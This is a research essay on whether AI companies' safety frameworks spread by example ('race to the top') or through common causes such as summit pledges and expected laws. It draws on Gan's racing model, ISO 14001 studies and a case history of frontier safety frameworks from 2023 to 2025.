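In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, examines restraint in more detail by modeling three AI companies during a dangerous period. This period begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It spends 5 per cent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Faster progress leaves less time to learn about safety. A catastrophe at any company would destroy what all three stand to gain. At the end of the period, one company wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning against a given rival by 2.5.

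A company in this position will accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, and derives the reduction that a racing company demands:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards, *κ* is the advantage from each month of head start, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent, a *κ* of 7.5 per cent and a prize worth half the industry's value, the total is about 8.3 per cent a month. If one rule set the same research share for all three companies, a month's delay would be worthwhile for any reduction above *r*, which is 0.25 per cent in this example.

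The difference has two causes. A company acting alone considers only the third of the danger that falls on itself, and it also gains by getting ahead of the others. Under a common rule, the companies consider the whole danger and none of them gets ahead.

In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies each spend 50 per cent of their computing power on capability research. They get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The best common rule for the companies would cut the research share to 0.06 per cent, lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

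Gan then makes one company slow down while the other two remain free to choose.

| The restrained company's research share | What each rival chooses | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three used the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one company almost stops, its rivals slow down, from 50 per cent to 35 per cent. But the industry gets only 27 per cent of the safety benefit that a common rule would bring.

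The rivals in Gan's model make this partial slowdown because their chances of winning have changed, not because they are following an example, so it is not a race to the top. With one competitor nearly out of the running, each of the other two already has a better chance of the prize, so a further head start is worth less to it. Gan also shows that small amounts of restraint can make rivals speed up, if the prize is small enough compared with what every surviving company keeps.

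In the model, companies don't lose recruits or customers for failing to match a safer competitor, and their decisions don't take income from customers into account. The model therefore can't show whether Amodei's channels work, but it gives an idea of what they would have to overcome. Gan expects that the voluntary accord six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 won't change the pace of the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

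One of Gan's results bears on the sharing of safety techniques. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the chance of catastrophe at the original speed falls from 75 to 63 per cent. The companies then respond to the lower risk by racing faster, raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 66 per cent. Across the cases that Gan tried with more productive safety research, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 per cent of the gain.

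These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would spend half of their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a racing company requires about 7 times as much reduction in danger for each month of delay as a common rule would, compared with 33 times in the main scenario. The companies in the model also keep their research share fixed, whereas real companies could respond to each other month by month.

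### Voluntary standards in other industries

The corporate sense has its own scholarly literature, which doesn't rest on Vogel's argument about strict laws. An early example is *Ratcheting Labor Standards* (Sabel, O'Rourke and Fung, 2000), a proposal to improve factory conditions around the world through competition among firms.

By then, many large brands had adopted voluntary codes of conduct for their suppliers. Sabel and colleagues saw two problems with these codes. Public pressure might move only the most conscientious companies, or those most exposed to publicity. And a company that didn't care could adopt a vague code and hire a friendly auditor to praise its intentions. This is much like the imitation policy in the table above.

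Their alternative would work in stages:

1. Each firm reports its wages, hours and working conditions to an accredited monitor.
2. The monitor checks the report and ranks the firm against its peers, both on its present conditions and on how fast they are improving.
3. The monitor publishes the rankings and its methods, so that the public can tell a demanding inspection from a lenient one.
4. The best results that firms have achieved become the basis for new minimum standards, backed by sanctions.
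5. As leading firms improve further, the standards rise again.

Sabel and colleagues called the result a race to the top. Good firms would seek out strict monitors to prove their merits, and good monitors would want to work with the best firms. The proposal also meets the matching condition. Leading footwear and clothing firms already inspected their suppliers closely for quality and punctual delivery, so checking working conditions too would cost them relatively little.

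Ayres, in *Monetize Labor Practices*, agreed that independent audits could start a race towards the top. Consumers have good reason to distrust what a manufacturer says about its own factories, but a credible monitor would let the manufacturer benefit from real improvements. He worried about the emphasis on ratcheting, however, because a firm that expects every improvement to become its next minimum has a reason to improve slowly.

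AI companies compete without most of this system, so Anthropic's example has to influence rivals mainly through what developers publish about themselves and what recruits happen to know. Embedded evaluators would bring the industry closer to the system that Sabel and colleagues proposed, provided that the public could compare the findings across companies. Their paper did not test whether such a system would work.

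There is more evidence on ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for how organisations manage their environmental effects. An auditor certifies that a firm has a suitable management system, but the standard sets no limit on its pollution. According to *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*, more than 220,000 facilities in over 150 countries held certificates by the end of 2009, although getting one costs a significant amount.

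Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years to see whether trade helped to spread the standard. They found that it did when a country's main export markets had adopted the standard. As in the California effect, the standard spread through exports, but firms adopted it by choice and no strict law had to come first.

The result does not establish Amodei's claim. National figures can't show which firm followed which, and the pressure most likely comes from foreign buyers who prefer certified suppliers. In AI, the closest equivalent would be large business customers that insist on certain safety practices before signing a contract. In *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, Liston-Heyes and Heyes also found substantial publication bias in research on whether exporting firms are more likely to adopt the standard, so the published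 studies of firms, taken together, probably overstate how much exports matter.

*Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*, a later study of 129 countries, suggests that pressure from exports and foreign investment works only where domestic governance is weak. Buyers may learn little from a certificate if the supplier's government already enforces strict rules. This is mildly encouraging for the idea of a corporate race to the top, because the law on frontier AI is still thin, so outsiders can learn more from a company's voluntary practices.

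A standard can also change what firms do. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash compare a voluntary programme to a club whose members share a good reputation. A firm that took the same environmental measures alone would not benefit from the club's name. In data on about 3,700 American facilities, they found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. Because those regulations were already law, this is stronger evidence that a voluntary programme can help firms meet their legal obligations than that it can replace those obligations.

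### The developers who do not follow

Even if one company's example influences its rivals as Amodei describes, it may not influence all of them. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made this objection in *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025. He accepts that competition can make models safer, because customers complain about unreliable ones and companies hurry to fix them. But he argues that pressure to improve does not bring every developer up to a safe minimum. Meta, for instance, published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

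The matching condition shows why some developers might hold out. Imagine five companies that could each adopt a safety practice at a cost of 10. Four would lose 15 without it, so they adopt it. The fifth sells mostly to customers who don't care about safety and hires people who feel the same way. It would lose only 4 without the practice, so it doesn't adopt it. The average level of safety rises a good deal, but anyone who wants help with a dangerous project can still go to the fifth company.

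The holdouts are also likely to be the companies that care least about their reputation for safety. Sabel and colleagues similarly feared that voluntary codes would miss the less conscientious firms. In Rinehart's account of 2025, the exception was xAI. A law can directly change the costs for such a company. If going without the practice also brought an expected fine of 7, the fifth company would lose 11 instead of 4, and adopting the practice for 10 would be cheaper.

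Adler therefore wants to "lift up the floor" with minimum safety practices for all frontier developers, in addition to whatever competition achieves. He notes that, to his knowledge, Anthropic has not claimed that a race to the top is enough. Amodei's November 2026 essay is mostly about legislation. He asks Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and to limit how fast these companies can use AI to improve AI.

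## How mixing the two meanings inflates the evidence

Amodei wants Anthropic's example to influence other companies, and he also wants Congress to pass laws that bind them. Someone who shares both hopes will welcome a rival's safety framework and then a state law that requires one. Adler observes in *Don't rely on a race to the top* that Anthropic often cites its framework as evidence of how such a race can work, so it matters what counts as a success. Counting both frameworks and laws as successes of the race to the top suggests a long record of voluntary norms spreading, but many of these examples have another possible explanation or repeat an earlier example.

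### From companies to states

The simplest mistake is to change the unit partway through an argument, such as from companies to states. For example, someone might argue that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic, then California, New York and Illinois did too, so good practice is spreading by example.

States do not compete with Anthropic for researchers or customers, so Amodei's account of companies competing for recruits and reputation can't explain why a state passes a law. Legislators may act because voters are worried, because another government has acted or because Congress hasn't. In a letter about California's plans, OpenAI (2025) urged the state to align with standards the United States and the European Union were adopting. A state that took this advice would be following other governments, regardless of its view of Anthropic.

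Counting twelve companies and three states as fifteen adopters also makes the practice look more widespread than it is, because a state's law can cover companies that already have frameworks. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, California's SB 53 covers only about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five had published frameworks before the state passed the law in September 2025. SB 53 changed what they must do, but it led few additional companies, if any, to adopt a framework.

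### Borrowed support from the California effect

Carmakers met strict limits on car exhaust because they wanted market access, but that motive gives AI companies no reason to copy Anthropic's strict safety policies. A reader who knows how far the exhaust limits have spread may still find it easy to believe that the safety policies will spread to other AI companies.

It is hard to find an author who openly cites the California effect as proof that AI companies will copy one another. Writers on AI who use the idea usually apply it to law. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* uses the term as the heading for a discussion of California's reasons for regulating. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* also cites California's record of setting standards, but it proposes compulsory audits, arguing that voluntary policies are breaking under competitive pressure.

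The mixing is mostly implicit and happens largely through shared words. "Race to the top" has decades of research behind it in political economy, and a listener may assume that this research supports the corporate idea too. "Voluntary" causes similar confusion. Siegmann and Anderljung ask whether firms outside the EU will "voluntarily comply" with its AI rules, meaning follow an existing law where it doesn't apply. When Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) voluntary, it means that no government had made such a rule. A company that extends a legal requirement to the rest of its customers has not shown that it would have adopted the requirement without the law.

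*Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012), a review of research on how policies spread between countries, treats the export-led spread of the voluntary standard ISO 14001 as an extension of the California effect. A defender of the corporate idea could use this research more carefully by resting the argument on that case alone. The argument would then be a claim about buyers, which researchers could test by looking at what buyers write into their contracts, and it wouldn't need evidence from car exhaust laws.

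### Many signatures, one pledge

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies, which Gan names as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, joined the US president in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits at each company, starting with internal monitoring of what its models can do and how well aligned they are. If all six now introduce such monitoring, this should not be counted as six companies separately deciding it was worthwhile, because they signed the same text together with the president.

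The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 raise the same problem on a larger scale. Twenty leading AI companies signed them, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, judges that the text was probably negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit. Signatories promised, among other things, to write and publish a safety framework. In February 2025, Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* reported from the next summit, in Paris, that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 were all publishing frameworks. Counting these as five free decisions to follow Anthropic would ignore the companies' earlier promise to publish them.

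In *On waves, clusters, and diffusion*, the political scientists Elkins and Simmons (2005) propose using "diffusion" only for processes in which decisions depend on one another but nobody coordinates them. Companies that negotiate a joint text are coordinating, so by this definition their signatures are not diffusion.

The signatures are still some evidence, since a company can refuse to sign. Anthropic's policy may also have influenced the wording of a pledge, and through it the behaviour of every company that signed. But it would have had that influence once, during the drafting, rather than separately on each of the twenty companies.

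The British scientist Francis Galton raised the underlying problem in 1889, when he commented on a paper that compared marriage customs among many peoples. He pointed out that some of the tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicates of the same original". Gilardi (2012), in *Interdependence*, quotes a later version of the point from the political scientists Przeworski and Teune, who wrote that if cases are similar because of diffusion, "there is only one independent observation".

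### One law, counted twice

An argument for a race to the top can count one law as two pieces of evidence. Someone might say that California based its law on the companies' frameworks, which shows how far Anthropic's example reached, and then add that California has joined the race by adopting the practice. The first claim treats the law as a product of company practice, and the second treats it as an independent decision to join in. If the law grew out of the frameworks, it can't also be a separate case of someone choosing to follow them.

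The laws plausibly grew out of company practice. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that politicians had to work with the industry's existing approach to pass anything, so they built legislation around the voluntary frameworks. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. It describes the emerging consensus as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". On either account, the laws resemble the frameworks because legislators wrote them that way.

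A tally that includes the early policies, the laws and the documents companies publish to comply with those laws counts the same practice three times. SB 53, for example, requires the companies it covers to publish a framework, and Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet such requirements.

The idea of turning company policies into law also predates Anthropic's RSP. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published two months earlier in July 2023, argued that self-regulation would probably be insufficient for frontier AI but often provides a foundation for other kinds of regulation. Companies and legislators may both have been following advice already in circulation.

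### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic's February 2026 announcement is more careful than the arguments above, but it does not fully separate companies from governments. The relevant passage is one item in its list of the RSP's successes.

In this item, Anthropic first states that its policy encouraged other companies to adopt "somewhat similar standards" and offers OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks as evidence. Its claims about governments are weaker. It says that the "principles behind these voluntary standards, including those in the RSP", have "helped to inform" early AI policy. It then says only that governments have started to require frameworks, with California, New York and the EU as examples. Anthropic ends by saying that encouraging such frameworks across the industry was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do".

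"Helped to inform" is a modest claim, because it allows for other influences on the laws and Anthropic shares the credit with the other companies' standards. Anthropic also aimed to inform law before these laws passed. In 2023, Amodei called such policies a prototype for regulation.

The weakness is in how Anthropic arranged the passage. Anthropic puts the laws under an opening claim about other companies, as if they continued the same story. The final sentence, about encouraging frameworks for the industry, covers both voluntary frameworks and those that governments required. A hurried reader may therefore apply the strong verb "encourage" to the laws and conclude that the RSP led California to legislate, which Anthropic did not write.

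The announcement's list of original aims has the same ambiguity. Anthropic defines a race to the top as a process among "industry players", but puts the hope of informing law under the same heading. Two separate entries would be clearer. Two rivals adopted similar frameworks soon after Anthropic did, which is weak evidence for the corporate sense. The claim that company policies gave legislators a model is about how governments make law, so it needs evidence from the drafting of the bills.

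### The opposite mistake

The same confusion can make the case that AI companies follow each other's example look weaker than it is. The Trump administration has made deregulation the centre of its AI policy. CSIS describes an action plan that opens with a call to remove "red tape" and a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. These policies show that Anthropic has not brought about the federal law it hoped for, but they are weak evidence of whether OpenAI or Google copies Anthropic's practices. Citing them as proof that the race to the top has failed would mix the two meanings.

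Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, comes close to this mistake. The essay sensibly warns that rivals' frameworks may resemble the RSP because all the companies faced similar regulatory pressure. But its scenario in which other companies converge on Anthropic's practices requires firm enforcement of the EU's AI Act and a US law that backs those practices. Dubach then treats the absence of a US law as a reason to discount the scenario. The lack of such a law is poor evidence that leading by example fails, just as convergence forced by a law would have been poor evidence that it works.

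Anthropic lists slow government action among its disappointments, which is fair because informing law was one of the policy's aims. Deregulation may make the corporate idea easier to test. If a safety practice spreads among companies that expect no new law, they are probably not adopting it just to prepare for regulation.

### What the double counting does to a probability

A worked example can show how much these mistakes matter. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

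Suppose the AI companies' frameworks are similar either because the leader's example mattered or because of a common cause, such as a summit pledge or an expected law. Either would produce similar frameworks, so the similarity is only weak evidence for one explanation over the other. Suppose it is 1.2 times as likely if the leader's example mattered. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now put the odds at 1.2 to 1 in favour of example, which is a probability of 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 55 per cent.

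Now suppose twelve companies have frameworks, and the same person treats each as independent evidence. They would multiply the odds by 1.2 twelve times. If they also counted three state laws as adoptions, they would multiply the odds by 1.2 three more times.

| What the person counts | Odds in favour of example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Similar frameworks, as one observation | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
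| Twelve adoptions, as if independent | 1.2¹² ≈ 8.9 to 1 | 90% |
| Twelve adoptions and three state laws | 1.2¹⁵ ≈ 15.4 to 1 | 94% |

The person has moved from a near toss-up to near certainty while learning almost nothing new. Multiplying by 1.2 for each framework is correct only if each framework is still 1.2 times as likely under the first explanation once we know about the earlier frameworks. If a pledge led one company to publish, we would expect the other signatories to publish too, so the later frameworks add almost no evidence.

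The frameworks may amount to more than one independent observation but fewer than twelve. If they came in three batches with unrelated origins, the odds would be 1.2³, or about 1.7 to 1, and the probability 63 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of separate events that led companies to adopt frameworks, which can be much smaller than the number of companies.

The state laws may even count against the view that example mattered. The companies may have written their frameworks because they saw regulation coming, and the arrival of regulation makes that explanation a little more plausible. If the three laws together were 0.9 times as likely on the view that example mattered as on the view that it did not, they would reduce the odds that it mattered from 1.2 to 1.08, and the probability from 55 to 52 per cent.

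Better evidence would help far more than a longer list of adoptions. For example, a memo might show a rival's managers deciding to adopt a practice because they had lost two recruits to Anthropic over it. If such a memo were five times more likely to exist if Anthropic's example influenced rivals than if it did not, finding it would raise the probability of that influence from 55 to 86 per cent, about as much as nine independent adoptions would.

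### Common cause

The sociologist Max Weber described people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower starts, responding to the rain and not to one another. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) quote this example in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, a study of how researchers can overlook a shared cause.

In the mid-1950s, sociologists studied how 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities began to prescribe tetracycline, a new antibiotic. The study became a classic on social contagion because doctors seemed to adopt the drug after their colleagues did. But it left out the drug companies' marketing. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in one year, and its sales representatives also visited doctors. Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalysed the doctors' decisions with added data on advertising and found that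 the contagion effect disappeared once they controlled for marketing.

They also caution against inferring contagion from the shape of an adoption curve. Researchers often do this when adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. But a steadily falling price can produce the same curve if buyers differ in how much they are willing to pay, even if none of them knows what the others have bought.

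AI companies could all be responding to the same outside event, such as a summit, an alarming new model or a law that everyone expects. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) notes that industries have reason to regulate themselves when they think public regulation is inevitable, because doing so helps them shape that regulation. After OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let a US government institute test its models before release, the economist Brian Albrecht told GZERO Media (2024) that this was "a very standard response to expected regulation". He added that it is always hard to know how voluntary such steps are.

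An expected law is an especially misleading common cause because companies can respond to it before it passes. According to the claim about Anthropic, the company published its policy, rivals followed and governments then legislated. Events could have happened in the same order if all the companies had been preparing for legislation from the start.

### Four mechanisms and what each would leave behind

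Research on how policies spread offers a way to separate these possibilities. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, take as their null hypothesis that every government decided independently. They then distinguish four mechanisms through which one government's choice can affect another's:

- Coercion: a powerful country or organisation changes the costs and benefits for a weaker one, as the International Monetary Fund does when it attaches conditions to a loan.
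- Competition: a government matches its economic rivals for fear of losing investment or exports to them.
- Learning: a government treats other countries' experience as evidence of what a policy will do.
- Emulation: a government adopts a policy because its peers or respected experts consider it proper, whether or not it has evidence that the policy works.

Each mechanism requires different evidence. To establish coercion, a researcher has to identify the powerful party, show that it wanted the policy and trace how it exerted pressure. If governments are competing, they should respond specifically to their direct rivals. One of the symposium's studies found that developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties when their main competitors had done so. If governments are learning, they should adopt a policy after seeing evidence that it works. Governments that are emulating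 others may make promises they don't carry out. Many countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights, but welfare spending then rose only in developed countries.

Sociologists have found similar patterns among companies. Gilardi cites research that found large American firms from 1919 to 1979 were more likely to reorganise into divisions if others in their industry had done so. Companies may copy their peers because they can't tell which arrangement works best. Others change to comply with new rules, as when American companies revised their financial reports.

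Amodei's race to the top relies mainly on competition for recruits and customers and on learning from published techniques. Emulation would also fit the corporate definition, although rivals might then adopt policies they don't carry out. Coercion and common cause would not fit, because rivals would not be responding to the leader's example. Gilardi classes the California effect under competition, but in that case a government that controls access to a market sets the strict standard.

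The table applies these ideas to a safety practice that one AI company introduces first. The predictions in it are tendencies, and a company may have several motives at once.

| Explanation | Timing | Content | Who adopts | Who does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | After a demand or threat, often by a deadline | Whatever the powerful party asked for | Companies that depend on that party for contracts, permission or market access | Companies beyond its reach |
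| Competition | After a company loses recruits or customers to the leader, or fears it will | Mainly the features that recruits and customers can see | The leader's closest rivals | Companies with different customers and staff |
| Learning | After results are available, and faster if they are good | The parts that worked, with improvements | Companies with the same problem and access to the results | Companies that find the results poor or irrelevant |
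| Emulation | Once the practice is respectable, without waiting for results | The leader's terms and structure, perhaps without the means to carry them out | Companies that share the leader's advisers and professional circle | Companies outside that circle |
| Common cause | In a cluster around an outside event, or before an expected one | What the event called for, with differences elsewhere | Companies exposed to the event, whether or not they compete with the leader | Companies not exposed to it, even close rivals |

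Timing alone rarely shows why a rival published a framework. A rival that publishes one a few months after the leader could be competing, emulating or responding to the same event. The framework's content can reveal more, especially if it repeats a mistake. Gilardi recounts that Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of foreign tax regimes so literally that the Venezuelan law referred to the Mexican constitution. Mexico's list had included Venezuela, so Venezuela blacklisted itself. A common cause could explain why both countries wanted a blacklist, but not why Venezuela's included Venezuela. In AI, a comparable clue would be a rival's framework that reproduced an unusual category or error from the RSP.

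Companies that fit one explanation but not another are also useful evidence. If a close competitor of Anthropic had signed no pledge and expected no law but adopted the practice anyway, a common cause would be a poor explanation. It would be a good explanation if companies that barely compete with Anthropic all published in the same week.

The mechanisms can be hard to tell apart. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that a government may follow the International Monetary Fund's advice because it needs a loan, because it has come to share the Fund's ideas, or both. An outside event and an example can also both shape an outcome. *Diffusion or Confusion?* (2016) used data on 125 autocracies from 1875 to 2004 and found that economic crises triggered the autocracies' collapse, while diffusion influenced whether a democracy or another autocracy came next. Similarly, a summit pledge might explain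 why AI companies published frameworks when they did, while the RSP influenced what they wrote. Anthropic would then deserve credit for some of the content, even if its example had not caused the companies to publish.

Agreements to let the US government test models before release are a small test case for the table. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in 2026. CSIS discusses the new agreements alongside a change of attitude in Washington. In April, Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House had begun to consider government review of the most capable models. If competition with OpenAI and Anthropic had been enough to make the other three sign, we might have expected them to do so much sooner. Their all signing in 2026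 fits better with a common cause, or with mild coercion if they hoped to avoid a compulsory review. Anthropic may still have influenced its rivals indirectly, through the government, because its model helped to cause the alarm.

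## The spread of safety frameworks from 2023 to 2025 as a worked case

Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by March 2025, eighteen months after Anthropic published the first. Anthropic claims that its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), encouraged the others. The rival explanation is that governments and a non-profit called METR were already promoting such policies, several companies were moving towards them in parallel, and Anthropic finished first. The timing and wording of the frameworks, and which companies never published one, help to decide between these explanations.

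### The order of events

| Date | What companies published | What happened outside the companies |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | | The White House announces voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's RSP takes effect | |
| September 2023 | | Britain's Technology Secretary asks leading companies for their safety policies |
| 26 September 2023 | | METR publishes its proposal for RSPs |
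| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI announces that it will write a policy | |
| 27 October 2023 | Companies answer the British request | Britain publishes its own list of recommended practices |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | |
| Later in May 2024 | | In Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks by the next summit, and four more join later |
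| Between the Seoul summit and March 2025 | Frameworks from Magic, Naver, Cohere and Nvidia | |
| February 2025 | Frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 | The Paris summit, which was the Seoul deadline |

Anthropic writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. This is accurate for OpenAI, which took three months, but generous for Google DeepMind, which took eight.

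The Seoul pledge can also be given too much credit. Three of the twelve frameworks existed before the Seoul summit, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) shows, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) places all twelve after it.

### Where the idea came from

METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 it was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asks a developer to state which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, what protections it needs, how it will test for warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments.

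METR, then called ARC Evals, published its framework a week after Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, but METR had the idea first. Anthropic wrote in the policy that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. It also mentioned policy proposals emerging in Britain, the European Union and the United States, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration".

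METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Holden Karnofsky with help on framing and language. Karnofsky, then on leave from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked with METR to develop the idea and pitch it. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, according to a podcast transcript on Podchaser, and he joined the company himself in 2025. METR's proposal and Anthropic's policy therefore came from overlapping groups of people and were not independent inventions.

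It is less clear how many other developers METR had approached by September 2023. METR wrote that it had been consulting "several parties", but the attached note refers to only one company, Anthropic, along with a California state senator and the British Technology Secretary. METR thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, perhaps because it knew that others were interested or because it expected them to follow Anthropic's example.

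The White House commitments came earlier still, and they influenced Anthropic as well as its rivals. Anthropic noted that the release safeguards it required for its existing models overlapped substantially with what it and other companies had promised in July. The commitments are a weaker explanation for the stricter safeguards Anthropic promised for more dangerous models, and for its promise to pause if it could not provide them in time.

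Without Anthropic, then, METR would still have had its proposal and the British government could still have asked for policies, but no major developer would have tried the idea yet. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to call the measure impractical. Such a commitment is a real contribution, regardless of who thought of the measure first.

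### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its plans five weeks after Anthropic's RSP and one day before the British government published the companies' policies. The entry *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, dates OpenAI's update for the summit to 26 October 2023. OpenAI's announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, referred to the company's July commitments and its contributions to the summit, and said that a new team would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy".

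A company might have moved this quickly because it was reacting to Anthropic or because it needed something to show at a summit. OpenAI was also a close rival of Anthropic, had made the White House commitments and had received the British request, so we would expect it to act under every explanation.

The wording is more informative because OpenAI's October list of risks included "autonomous replication and adaptation", METR's term for an AI's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. This suggests that OpenAI was drawing on METR's work, directly or through someone else.

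OpenAI may have taken another phrase from Anthropic. The first RSP defined catastrophic risk in terms of thousands of deaths or "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines it as a risk that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or severely harm or kill many people. METR's September proposal does not contain this figure, but both companies could have found it in an earlier source.

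OpenAI also recognised other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies". It linked those words to METR's proposal and did not name Anthropic. But Anthropic was the only company with such a policy at the time, so OpenAI probably had it in mind too. The missing name is weak evidence, because a company has little reason to advertise a rival. Much later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, again credited METR with introducing the idea, along with "industry best practices".

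This is moderate evidence that Anthropic's policy affected what OpenAI wrote. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would not have published a framework without Anthropic's policy, because OpenAI was already preparing for a summit whose hosts were asking for one.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites its influences in a footnote, which links to the British government's list of practices, METR's proposal, Anthropic's RSP and OpenAI's framework. The company also thanks METR for its expertise. The footnote is the most direct written evidence that a competitor's drafters had seen the RSP.

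But that footnote lists Anthropic as one of four influences, and Google DeepMind uses the British government's term, "Responsible Capability Scaling", for the general approach. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) adds that the framework builds on the company's own research into testing models for dangerous capabilities.

The date suggests a common cause. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reports that the company planned to discuss the framework in Seoul the following week. Google DeepMind also published its February 2025 revision the week before a summit, this time in Paris, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). Together, the two dates suggest that the company timed its releases for summits, though either alone would be weak evidence.

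We can therefore be fairly confident that Google DeepMind learned from Anthropic, among others, and that the Seoul summit influenced when it published its framework. But we can't infer from this whether it would have written one without Anthropic.

### One request to several companies

The British request is useful for comparison because the companies it reached then behaved differently. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas in which it asked for policies, starting with responsible capability scaling. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* explains that, under such a policy, a company would state in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause.

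The announcement named six companies, and the UK government's list of published policies includes a seventh, Inflection. In a parliamentary answer after the summit, the government welcomed all seven responses and encouraged more policies of this kind.

The request does not seem to have been enough to get all seven companies to publish a detailed framework. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had one by the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon took until 2025, and Inflection had still not published one when METR compiled its list of frameworks.

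So something influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind more than it did the others. It may have been competition with Anthropic, since they were its closest rivals for researchers and for the best model. They may also have had closer ties to METR, or have expected to reach dangerous capabilities sooner. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it is evidence that government requests weren't the only cause.

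### The Seoul deadline

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks as of March 2025. Nine of them appeared after the Seoul summit, where companies promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit. At least five of those nine came out around the Paris summit, including Meta's, which followed Anthropic's by 17 months. METR still counted twelve in its December edition, so no new framework had appeared in the nine months since March.

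The late adopters clearly cluster at the February 2025 deadline. By a rough calculation, if each of the nine companies had been equally likely to publish in any of the 19 months from June 2024 to December 2025, the chance of five or more publishing in February 2025 would be less than 1 in 20,000.

This is strong evidence about timing, although Anthropic's example could have influenced the companies' decision to sign the pledge. In the earlier probability calculation, the eleven adoptions after Anthropic's should therefore count as about three observations: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul pledge.

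Despite the pledge, eight of the twenty signatories had no framework for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no framework at all: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

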